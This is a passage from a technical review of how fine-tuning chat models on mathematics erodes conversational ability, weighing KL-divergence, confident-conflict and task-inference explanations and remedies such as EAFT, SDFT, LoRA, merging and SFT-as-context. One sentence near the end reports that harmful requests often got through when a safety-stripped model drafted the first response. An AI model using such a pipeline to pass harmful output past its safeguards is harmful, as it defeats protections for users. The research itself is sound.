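The table gives little support to Huan and colleagues' view that the smaller shift under RL is a sign that RL preserves general abilities. The RL model and the SFT model with thinking on shifted by almost the same amount, 36.9 and 38.2, yet their average scores differ by 32 points. Some of that gap probably comes from how the tests score long reasoning. The chat model is a clearer counterexample because it shifted the most and has by far the best scores. A large shift can just as well mean that a model has learned to converse.

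Released models show the same problem. LIMO-32B and s1.1-32B were trained from the same model, and both moved by 7.5 on the non-reasoning tests, but LIMO lost 3 points on IFEval and s1.1 lost 26. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, moved by only 1.1 but lost 24 points on IFEval.

Another weakness in the comparison between SFT and RL is that Huan and colleagues used a learning rate of 5e-5 for SFT and 1e-6 for RL, so some of the difference in distance may come from step size.

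### KL divergence on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make a more specific claim about distance. They argue that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its parent, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere. For one prediction, it is:

KL = sum over all possible outputs of [parent's probability × ln(parent's probability / new probability)]

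Shenfeld and colleagues first tested this on a small image network, because they could train it hundreds of times. The network learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothes. For an even digit, any of the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 counted as correct, so the network could reach a perfect score in many ways.

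Suppose that, for a picture of a 6, the network starts by giving each even label 16% and each odd label 4%. It can reach perfect accuracy by giving each even label 20%, which multiplies those probabilities by 1.25. It can also do so by always answering 0, which multiplies one probability by 6.25 and reduces the other four even labels to zero. The second solution is much further from where the network started. RL samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, so it tends towards the nearer solution. SFT trains the network to match whatever labels it is given, and in one version of the experiment every even digit had the label 0.

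One curve relating KL divergence to forgetting fitted both the SFT and RL runs and explained 96% of the variation. Changes in weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in hidden activations explained 52% to 55%. The activation result agrees with the weak link between hidden-state shifts and test scores in the Qwen3-14B models.

Shenfeld and colleagues then found the set of fully correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions and used it for SFT. The network forgot even less than it did under RL. This is good evidence that the choice of training answers matters and that RL itself gives no special protection against forgetting. But the evidence comes from a three-layer network, and recognising items such as shoes is a very different skill from holding a conversation.

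The relationship was weaker in language models, with KL divergence explaining 71% of the variation for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The researchers trained this model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, then tested it on six older abilities, including instruction following and coding. Mathematics showed the sharpest trade-off, as even small gains from SFT came with large losses in the older abilities. The SFT answers for mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o, so the teacher models' writing styles may explain part of the difference between the two subjects.

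Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger KL divergence on the new task should disrupt older abilities. Their curve is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't explain how the disruption happens.

### Learning from the model's own answers

If distance matters, on-policy training should help, because a model rarely samples answers to which it assigns very low probability. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two were on-policy, and two trained the model on fixed answers. In each pair, one method learned only from correct answers and the other also used wrong ones. Both on-policy methods caused less forgetting for the same gain, whether or not they used wrong answers.

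Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, which includes an experiment on conversation. They trained two chat models on the arithmetic game Countdown. With SFT, the models learned from correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and with RL, from their own attempts. They then had the models answer the open-ended requests in AlpacaEval and reported how often a judge preferred the models' answers to GPT-4's.

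| Parent and training | Change on Countdown | Average change on other tests | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | – | – | 41.6% |
| SFT | +25.5 | −36.4 | 0.0% |
| RL | +60.4 | +0.5 | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | – | – | 36.5% |
| SFT | +10.4 | −29.2 | 0.4% |
| RL | +29.2 | +0.3 | 34.6% |

After two passes of training on 10,000 arithmetic puzzles, the SFT versions of both models had almost no wins on ordinary requests. Win rates were higher after SFT on general knowledge questions (11.6% for Llama and 19.9% for Qwen) and after SFT on instruction following (23.5% and 22.5%). None of the RL versions' win rates fell by more than two points.

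Gradual loss of knowledge seems unlikely to cause a win rate as extreme as zero. The models may have been answering everything as if it were a puzzle, much as base models trained on chess replied to everything with a game. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues don't show any of the answers.

They also tested which part of RL protected the models from forgetting. Removing the penalty for moving away from the parent model usually made little difference, and so did switching to a simpler RL algorithm, although the simpler algorithm learned the new tasks less well. The source of the answers mattered more, and so did when they were sampled. Models still forgot a lot when they learned from correct answers that they had sampled once, before training. Those answers start out on-policy but stop matching what the model would write as its weights change. Sampling new answers at the start of each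 pass reduced the forgetting to little or nothing.

To explain this, Chen and colleagues represent a model's behaviour as a curve with two humps, one for what it already does and one for the new task. SFT has to assign probability to all the training answers, so it first stretches the new hump towards them and then moves probability there from the old hump. RL shifts the new hump towards the target and barely changes the old one. In their simulation, SFT lost 12% of the overlap with the old behaviour. When the model had only one hump, RL instead lost slightly more than SFT (70% against 64%). RL also began to forget when the target was far from anything the model already did. On-policy training may therefore protect a chat model less when the mathematics is far beyond what it can already do.

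The link between KL divergence and forgetting was also weaker in these experiments. Across the runs of two small models, the correlation was 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a higher KL divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on its own earlier answers to knowledge questions, the KL divergence was 39.3 and the model lost 34.6 points on other tests. Training it on answers from the larger Llama model led to a higher KL divergence, 48.4, but a smaller loss, 28.9 points.

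Joshi and colleagues largely avoided severe forgetting in several of the same comparisons just by using gentler settings, so off-policy answers alone are not enough to cause it.

### Conflict with confident predictions

A distance measure treats all departures from the parent model alike. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* that most of the damage comes from "confident conflicts", tokens where the model confidently predicts one thing and the training answer has another. In their example, the model expects "ball" and the training answer has "truncated icosahedron".

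To find them, Diao and colleagues used two numbers. One is the probability of the target token. The other is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the possible tokens:

H = −sum over tokens of [probability × ln(probability)]

Suppose the target has a probability of 1%. If another token has 95%, entropy is low and the model strongly predicts that token instead. If 99 other tokens have 1% each, entropy is high and the model favours no token. In both cases, training pushes the target up by 0.99. It also pushes the 95% token down by 0.95 in the first case, but pushes each of the other tokens down by only 0.01 in the second.

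Diao and colleagues say that gradients are very large when the model confidently predicts something other than the training target, and smaller when it is uncertain. But for targets with the same probability, the gradient across all the logits is only about 1.4 times as large in the first case as in the second. If confident conflicts are especially harmful, it is more likely because the update changes something the model had firmly learned than because the gradient is larger.

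In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues left out of the loss any token in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and the model kept nearly all of its general ability. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because removing the suspected cause eliminated most of the effect.

A later version left out the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability. The resulting model averaged 65.6 in mathematics, compared with 69.4 for ordinary SFT and 68.3 for the parent. It hadn't learned the new task at all, which makes its good retention less impressive. The low score also suggests that the model needs to learn from some of the tokens it is most confident about.

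Their main method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, or EAFT, keeps every token but gives less weight to those with low entropy:

loss = −sum over target tokens of [(H / ln 20) × ln p]

Here H is the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens, and dividing by ln 20, about 3.0, keeps the weight between 0 and 1. If 20 tokens have 5% each, the weight is 1 and the loss for a target among them stays at 3.0. If one token has 95% and five others, including the target, have 1% each, the entropy is 0.28 and the weight is 0.09, so the target's loss falls from 4.6 to 0.43.

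TALR reduces the weight of every improbable token, so it would treat these two targets much the same. EAFT reduces the weight of only the target that contradicts a confident prediction.

Diao and colleagues trained three chat models on 19,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by a much larger Qwen3 model. They also trained models on medical reasoning and tool use. The general score in the table averages three tests, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and working out what pronouns refer to in Chinese (CLUEWSC). Each cell gives the results for the parent, ordinary SFT and EAFT, in that order.

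| Domain and parent model | Score in the domain | IFEval | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 / 69.4 / 69.3 | 81.0 / 79.5 / 80.1 | 81.1 / 76.8 / 80.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 / 66.5 / 65.5 | 78.3 / 74.2 / 78.4 | 84.8 / 81.6 / 83.8 |
| Mathematics, GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 40.1 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 69.8 / 72.0 | 76.6 / 70.6 / 72.7 |
| Medicine, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.6 / 73.6 / 73.7 | 85.0 / 75.3 / 81.7 | 86.1 / 81.3 / 84.5 |
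| Tool use, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 60.5 / 61.4 / 60.8 | 81.0 / 77.8 / 78.6 | 81.1 / 74.8 / 77.5 |

EAFT lost less general ability than SFT in every row and scored within about a point of SFT in the training domain. The most convincing result for mathematics is from the 32B model, which gained more than 20 points in the subject and lost nothing on IFEval. In medicine, EAFT cut the IFEval loss from 9.7 points to 3.3 without lowering the medical score.

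For GLM4-9B, however, conflicts can explain only part of the damage. Its score on the general knowledge test fell from 70.2 to 57.3 with SFT and to 60.8 with EAFT. In the smallest mathematics experiment, most of the loss came from the Chinese pronoun test, where SFT lowered the score from 85.2 to 74.5.

All of these runs used a learning rate of 1e-5 and up to ten passes, and Diao and colleagues don't report any at a lower rate. Gentler training might have prevented some of the losses. They chose which checkpoint to report by its average score over all the tests, including the general ones. None of the tests involves open-ended conversation.

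Diao and colleagues found that many of the conflict tokens were specific names, such as "Jayden", rare terms, or errors in the data. It isn't obvious why learning that a word problem is about Jayden should make a model worse at following instructions. Perhaps a minority of the conflicts cause most of the harm, such as those that change how an answer starts or when it stops. Leaving out names and format tokens in separate runs would test this.

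### Answering as if the task were a different one

A model may also keep an ability but fail to use it. By this account, pretraining and chat training give a model many ways of responding, and the prompt determines which one it uses. Narrow fine-tuning then makes one of these much more likely whatever the prompt.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose mathematics training multiplies the odds of a mathematics-style answer by 100, whatever the prompt.

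| Prompt | Odds of a mathematics-style answer, before | Odds after | Share of answers in that style, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A textbook problem | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| How to split a rent bill fairly | 1 to 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| What to say to a flatmate who won't pay | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

The training has the same effect on the odds in every row, but a user would notice it mainly in the first two. Half of the model's answers about splitting the bill now look like worked solutions, but its ability to give good advice hasn't changed. The pattern across the rows fits the finding that models trained on school mathematics used the worked-solution style mainly when the prompt resembled a mathematics problem. It also fits the behavior of the nutrition model, which answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate figure when the greeting came inside its usual prompt.

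Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed this account in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). As Chen and colleagues summarise it, a fine-tuned model infers the wrong task from the prompt, and a carefully chosen prompt can restore the lost ability. Kotha and colleagues tested this by translating the prompt into another language, which keeps the request the same but makes it look less like the mostly English fine-tuning data. Translation restored some of the reasoning ability that models had apparently lost through training on code.

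If changing the prompt restores an ability, training can't have erased it, because the weights are still the same. Other studies provide similar evidence. Base models further trained on code seemed to have forgotten much less when their prompts included worked examples of the answer format. Turning thinking on or off changed Qwen3-14B's IFEval score by almost 48 points.

Changing the language of a prompt doesn't always prevent the trained behaviour. Tang and colleagues' nutrition models, trained only on English meal descriptions, almost never answered in the user's language when the descriptions were in other languages. The rest of the prompt was the same as in training, so this was a weaker test than translating the whole prompt. But it shows that a prompt can differ obviously from the training data and still produce the trained behaviour.

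*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai, Qiu and Ma, 2025) proposes that a fall in performance often reflects a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task, rather than a loss of the knowledge itself. In its experiments with synthetic data, the first steps of training on a new task could disrupt this alignment. Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score also dipped at the start of training on long mathematical traces, then recovered with further mathematics training.

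Brief retraining can also test whether an ability has survived. Chen and colleagues point to earlier work in which a little retraining revived behaviours that a model seemed to have lost. This is weaker evidence than reviving them by changing the prompt, since the retraining could have taught the behaviours again. To check, researchers could train the mathematics-trained chat model and the original base model on the same few hundred general conversations. If the chat model became a good assistant much faster, it must have kept something from its earlier training.

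Narrow fine-tuning did more harm to written answers than to multiple-choice scores, which may also be a clue to the cause. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability both ways to distinguish lost knowledge from difficulty in producing it. That would work for facts, but it's unclear what a multiple-choice test of writing a tactful message to a flatmate would measure.

### Which evidence can separate these explanations

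The results with on-policy data fit all three explanations. On-policy answers contain few confident conflicts because the model rarely samples tokens to which it assigns a low probability. Training on these answers also keeps the model close to its parent, and the answers resemble the way it already responds. We therefore can't tell which of these matters by showing that RL forgets less than SFT.

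Many of the measurements inside models also show only correlation. Training at a high learning rate could increase KL divergence, change the hidden states and damage conversation all at once, without any of the three causing another. The hidden-state shifts don't even correlate reliably with the damage.

The distance and conflict explanations predict different effects from training on improbable tokens. Suppose training raises a target token from 1% to 90% while the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence from the parent model at that position is then 2.2, whether the parent gave 95% to one other token or spread its probability over 99 tokens. If only distance mattered, both changes should do the same harm, but if conflict matters, training against the parent's 95% choice should do more.

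The closest test so far is the comparison between EAFT and TALR. In Diao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, both Qwen models scored almost four points higher on general tests with EAFT than with TALR, and they also did better at mathematics. For GLM4-9B, the advantage on general tests was less than two points. These results favour the conflict explanation, but Diao and colleagues used the same settings for every method, including a higher learning rate than TALR's creators had found best for most of their tasks. A cleaner test would compare two runs that reached the same mathematics score, one leaving out conflict tokens and the other leaving out an equal number of uncertain tokens, matched for probability.

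Changing the prompt can show whether a model still has an ability, but not why it stopped using it. Training on confident conflicts could cause the model to treat ordinary requests as mathematics. If so, a model trained without those tokens should stay closer to its parent on general prompts and answer them well without a special prompt. The chat models that lost almost every AlpacaEval comparison after arithmetic training would be good to test because they have so much performance to recover. Researchers could first read the models' answers, then repeat the requests in another language or with a few examples of good replies.

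## Ways to keep conversation without adding general chat data

A developer who has only mathematics problems and solutions can try to preserve the model's conversational ability with gentler training settings, or with methods such as TALR and EAFT, which give less weight to certain tokens. Other remedies bring the training answers closer to the model's own wording, limit how much the weights change, or keep the original chat model in use alongside the specialised one. Few studies have tested these remedies after mathematics training, and even fewer have used open-ended requests.

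| Remedy | Tested after mathematics training? | Tested on open-ended requests? | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the model's own correct answers | Yes | No | Many sampled answers per problem |
| Masking improbable tokens | Yes | No | A few minutes of GPU time |
| Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) | No | No | About 2.5 times the computation |
| Gold-conditioned distillation (GCD) | No | No | A second model pass over each answer |
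| Minifinetuning | On mathematical web text | No | A second model pass over each text |
| RAFT | No | Yes | Rewriting, judging and sampling answers |
| LoRA | Yes | Only with legal or mixed data | Often longer training, but less memory |
| Merging weights | Yes, with other subjects | Only after legal training | Almost none |
| SFT-as-context | Yes | No | Two models answer every request |

### Answers in the model's own wording

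*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to train chat models on MATH, a set of competition-style problems with human solutions. In one, the model wrote up to 32 answers to each problem and learned from the correct ones. In another, it learned from the human solutions after rephrasing them.

Masking took the least compute. The original model processes each human solution once, and training then ignores every token with a perplexity above 2.5. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so the ignored tokens are those to which the model gives a probability below 40%. For example, one human solution starts with "Denote the roots", while Llama's own answer starts with "Let". If Llama gave "Denote" a probability of 5%, its perplexity would be 20 and training would ignore it, but the word would stay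 in the text and the model would still use it to predict what follows.

The table shows changes relative to each model's original score. The other tests cover programming, database queries, school mathematics and science questions.

| Training answers | Llama 3 8B: MATH | Llama 3 8B: other tests | Gemma 2 2B: MATH | Gemma 2 2B: other tests | GPU time to prepare the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
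| Human solutions | −17.8% | −14.1% | −22.8% | −36.7% | None |
| Model's own correct answers | +9.6% | +0.3% | +9.1% | −1.7% | At least 2 days |
| Rephrased human solutions | +4.8% | −1.1% | −28.8% | −14.1% | 29 to 39 minutes |
| Human solutions with masking | +6.4% | −0.3% | +7.8% | −2.9% | 7 to 8 minutes |

Masking roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens prevented nearly all of the forgetting. It worked almost as well as training on the model's own answers and took a tiny fraction of the compute. Rephrasing worked for Llama but not for the much smaller Gemma, probably because a weak model introduces mistakes when it rewrites a solution.

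Ordinary training was a weak baseline, though, because the human solutions made both models worse even at MATH. The gains from the better methods were also small. A relative gain of 6.4% would raise a score of 30 to about 32, far less than chat models gain from long reasoning traces.

Neither method is likely to produce gains that large. A model can't learn from its own answers to a problem if all 32 are wrong, and masking would probably remove many words that long reasoning needs, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Chen and colleagues also showed that answers sampled once, before training, don't guarantee retention.

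### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced SDFT, which has the model write new answers throughout training. It needs a set of questions with demonstrations, which are good answers from an expert or another model. Each update works as follows:

1. The student, which is the model in training, gets only the question and writes an answer.
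2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, gets the question and the demonstration, with a prompt to respond in its own way.
3. The teacher doesn't write an answer. Instead, it reads the student's answer and calculates its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, so the teacher improves too.

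The loss at each position is the KL divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's. Suppose the question is how much 12 pens cost at three for £2, and the student's answer so far is "12 ÷ 3 = 4, so the cost is 4 ×". For the next token, the student assigns a probability of 60% to "3" and 40% to "2". The teacher, which is given a correct solution, assigns 5% to "3" and 95% to "2". The loss is 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.60), or about 0.70. Where the student's and teacher's probabilities match, the loss is zero. Training therefore concentrates on the mistake and leaves most of the student's wording alone.

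This works only if the demonstration makes the teacher much better without changing its style too much. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the training examples without demonstrations and 100% with them. When given demonstrations, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with ordinary SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on chemistry, tool use and medicine. They left out mathematics because chat models have usually had a lot of mathematics training already. On chemistry, SDFT beat SFT by four points with a 7B model and by seven with a 14B model, but it did worse than SFT with a 3B model, which learned too little from seeing the demonstrations. For all three tasks, the average score on six tests of older abilities hardly fell. The tests include IFEval, but none involves open-ended conversation.

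The comparison probably exaggerates SDFT's advantage over SFT, because the researchers chose each baseline's settings only by its score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues found that SFT did about as well as SDFT on chemistry and tool use when they also considered retention in choosing the settings.

SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. Because the teacher has a demonstration in its prompt, the student also learned to start some answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", even though the user had provided no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training largely fixed this.

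Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to use SDFT to turn an ordinary chat model into one that writes out long reasoning, which is a more serious limit for mathematics. SDFT seems better suited to a model that already reasons. When they trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions with answers but no reasoning, SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%.

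### Learning from fixed answers with softer targets

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, October 2026) is a follow-up that avoids the slow step of writing new answers. In its method, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD), the student and teacher both process the demonstration instead of newly written answers. The teacher's prompt contains the whole demonstration and an instruction to repeat it. The student gets only the question and the part of the answer so far, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

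SFT treats the demonstration's next word as the only right one. The GCD teacher still gives some probability to reasonable alternatives, such as "mass" where the demonstration has "weight". At positions where the teacher's predictions were uncertain, SFT raised the average probability of the demonstration's word to 94%, while GCD raised it to 86%.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B: tool use | Qwen2.5-3B: IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B: tool use | Llama-3.1-8B: IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B: recent news | Llama-3.1-8B: IFEval after news |
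|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 53.3 | 52.6 | 54.0 | 0.3 | 54.0 |
| SFT | 60.8 | 40.3 | 66.0 | 46.1 | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| SDFT | 55.7 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 53.6 | 5.8 | 50.1 |
| GCD | 66.3 | 38.5 | 67.0 | 47.8 | 45.8 | 50.6 |

Models trained with GCD learned new tasks well, but it isn't a reliable way to protect instruction following. The small Qwen model lost almost 15 points on IFEval with GCD, more than it lost with SFT. The runs that updated every weight used a learning rate of 5e-5, which had caused heavy forgetting in other chat models, so lowering the rate might protect instruction following more than switching from SFT to GCD did.

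SDFT kept Llama's IFEval score almost intact after tool-use training, but Llama got worse at using tools. SDFT also taught the model very little about news from after its training cutoff, probably because the student's own answers were nearly all wrong at first. Zhu and colleagues tried several learning rates on the news task, and none helped much. The tool-use result is harder to explain, since SDFT had worked well on that task with a 7B Qwen model. A developer would need to check that a model has learned the new task before crediting a method with retention.

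Neither study trained on mathematics, but Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Minifinetuning*, tested a related method on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Their teacher is the original model, which doesn't see the right token in advance. If it predicts the wrong token, a formula raises the right one just enough to lead by 0.25:

new probabilities = (1 − α) × original probabilities, plus α for the right token

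α = (p_top − p_right + 0.25) / (1 + p_top − p_right)

Suppose the original model assigns 60% probability to a wrong token and 10% to the right one. Then α is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5, and the student's targets are 30% for the wrong token and 55% for the right one. In SFT, the targets would be 0% and 100%.

With a model of 1.1 billion parameters, ordinary training reduced perplexity on the mathematical pages by 3.5% and increased it on general web text by 0.5%. Minifinetuning kept about three quarters of the gain (a 2.6% reduction) with about a fifth of the damage (a 0.1% increase). Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, so these results don't show whether the model can still hold a conversation.

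### RAFT and a test of open-ended answers

*RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines rewritten answers with distillation. The original chat model first rewrites each training answer, and a filter rejects rewrites whose meaning has drifted. Another model writes several combinations of each accepted rewrite and the original answer, and judge models pick the best one. The chat model then trains on these improved answers. During training it also writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities of the original chat model, which has the improved answer in its prompt.

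The RAFT experiments used three small chat models, trained on about 2,000 question-and-answer pairs in each of five areas, including law and science but not mathematics. They also used MS-Bench, in which three judge models vote on answers to subjective questions. Each cell below gives the average before training, after SFT and after RAFT.

| Model | New domain | MS-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
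| SmolLM3-3B | 10.6 / 12.8 / 17.2 | 68.0 / 61.5 / 66.8 | 31.2 / 24.9 / 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 / 15.1 / 16.5 | 46.0 / 36.8 / 40.1 | 51.2 / 49.9 / 51.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.6 / 17.1 / 21.6 | 52.5 / 31.5 / 43.2 | 55.5 / 53.4 / 53.9 |

On average, RAFT did better than SFT on all three measures for every model. It recovered most of SmolLM3's loss on MS-Bench, just over half of Phi's and about a third of Llama's. But RAFT did worse in some cases. After training on general web content, for example, Phi scored 31.5 on MS-Bench with RAFT and 40.0 with SFT.

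The SFT results also show that IFEval can miss serious damage to open-ended answers. On average, Phi lost 21 points on MS-Bench but only two on IFEval. After SFT on law, its MS-Bench score fell from 52.5 to 17.0, while its IFEval score stayed at about 55. Most of the other remedies haven't been tested on a benchmark like MS-Bench, so a good IFEval score doesn't show that users would still like the answers.

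Rewriting alone did little in Li and colleagues' tests. They tried an older method that shares the name SDFT, in which a model rewrites its training answers once. Its average MS-Bench scores were within about two points of SFT's. RAFT's extra steps make it the most complicated method to run, and some of its gain in the new domains may come from the additional model that improves the answers.

### LoRA and merged weights

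LoRA restricts training to a small addition to the original weights. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared it with full fine-tuning on mathematics (MetaMathQA) and coding examples. They started from Llama-2-7B, a base model, and measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science.

In mathematics, full fine-tuning and LoRA gave similar results. The best GSM8K score was 64.2% with full fine-tuning, after four passes over the data, and 63.4% with rank-256 LoRA, after eight. After 16 passes, the average on the multiple-choice tests was 55.9% with full fine-tuning and 56.7% with LoRA. Biderman and colleagues concluded that full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off for mathematics. For code, LoRA had a clear advantage, averaging 50.9% on the multiple-choice tests at rank 64, compared with 41.4% for full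 fine-tuning.

The study used MT-Bench only for models trained on a general mixture that included conversations. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on those models, which shows that a model can learn to converse with LoRA, but doesn't show that LoRA preserves this ability during mathematics training.

Newer tests of LoRA have mixed results. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but could forget more at high learning rates. This is a problem in practice because LoRA's best learning rates in the mathematics and code experiments were about ten times those for full fine-tuning. Training on the mathematical web pages increased perplexity on general text by 0.8% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning, and LoRA also learned less. Wu and colleagues used LoRA in all the MATH runs above, including those in which training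 on human solutions lowered scores on other tests by 14% and 37%.

In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA also caused a substantial loss in older abilities. Penalising changes that seemed likely to damage those abilities preserved roughly four percentage points more than plain LoRA did. But the method needs some data representing the older abilities, and a developer with only mathematics problems would have to find it.

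Merging limits the change after training instead. For every weight, the merged model takes a value between those of the two models:

merged weight = (1 − α) × parent's weight + α × specialised model's weight

If a weight is 0.20 in the parent and 0.30 in the specialised model, an α of 0.7 gives 0.27. The developer can try other values of α without further training, and running the combined model takes no more compute than running a single model. But choosing α requires a test of conversation, and a poor test could lead the developer to choose a value that works badly.

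Recent papers use merging for a closely related problem, improving a reasoning model's instruction following without weakening its reasoning. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) trains the reasoning model on instructions and merges the result with the original, using the largest ratio that preserves reasoning. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) combines a reasoning model with an existing instruction-tuned one, after removing the part of the weight difference that would disturb the format of the reasoning. This substantially improved instruction following and preserved reasoning.

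These results are encouraging for someone who already has a mathematics model and the chat model it was fine-tuned from, but simple merging can fail, as it did when Harmon and colleagues tried it with OpenThinker3-7B.

### Keeping the parent model

The parent can also stay in use unchanged. In SFT-as-context, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, it writes the final reply with help from the specialised model:

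1. The specialised model answers the user's request.
2. A program removes the reasoning text and keeps the final response.
3. The parent receives the request, this response and a fixed set of instructions. For mathematics and coding, these tell it to return the response unchanged unless it contains a definite error or breaks a rule in the request, and to make the smallest correction needed.
4. The parent writes the reply that the user sees.

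If the specialised model runs out of tokens or gets stuck in a loop, the parent answers alone. The method needs no training and no access to the weights, so it also works with models available only through an online service.

| Test | Chat parent | Specialised model | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics (8 pairs)** | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
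| MathIF, correct and every rule followed | 21.1 | 15.1 | 30.7 |
| MGSM, "answer" written in the user's language | 90.6 | 50.2 | 87.5 |
| **Coding (8 pairs)** | | | |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| CoQA | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| **Nutrition (3 pairs)** | | | |
| Recognises input that isn't food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

For the mathematics models, the method recovered 17.1 of the 18.6 points lost on IFEval and kept almost all of the gain on AIME. On MathIF, it did better than either model alone. In the polynomial problem that forbade capital letters, the parent model kept the specialised model's correct answer and changed the text to lower case.

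A router sends each request to only one of the two models, so it can't combine their strengths like this. Even a router that always picked the better of the two responses would have succeeded on only 27.2% of the MathIF problems, compared with 30.7% for SFT-as-context.

The second pass alone doesn't explain the improvement. In the nutrition experiments, the parent model's average error was 35.3 without an earlier answer as context, 36.6 with its own first answer, and 18.4 with the specialised model's answer.

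A small parent model sometimes makes a good response worse. On MathIF, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often returned only the boxed result. One problem asked how many players two baseball teams had, and the answer had to include the word "number". The specialised model solved the problem and used the word, but the parent cut the response to "33" and some hash marks. With SFT-as-context, the 7B models averaged 7.5 points below their parent on following every MathIF rule, while the 32B models scored 1.8 points below theirs.

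The wording of the instructions matters too. The version for mathematics and code repeats the user's request at the end. Without that repetition, the share of MathIF answers that followed every rule fell from 45.8% to 36.1%.

Tang and colleagues describe the second pass's overhead as modest because it added at most 13% to the number of generated tokens on the mathematics and coding tests. That comparison suits someone who already uses the specialised model, but not someone who runs an ordinary assistant. On IFEval, the mathematics models generated an average of 7,469 tokens before the parent generated 972. If the parent alone would have written about as much, the full process generates almost nine times as many tokens. The parent also has to read the first response, and both models have to stay available. LoRA would reduce the memory needed, because the specialised model could share the parent's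 weights.

An assistant that gets mostly everyday requests would use less compute if a router sent those requests, such as the question about rent, straight to the parent model and used both models only for requests involving mathematics. Conversation would then be unchanged whenever the router chose correctly.

None of these tests measures how SFT-as-context affects open-ended conversation, where its instructions could cause problems. They tell the parent not to rewrite for style or broaden the answer, so a cold or overly formal reply about the flatmate could pass through unchanged if it broke no explicit rule. The parent may not restore refusals either. Harmful requests succeeded 62% of the time on average when the first response came from a version of the model with its safety behaviour removed, compared with 17% for the parent alone. Different instructions might help with both problems,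 but a developer would need to test them on real conversations.
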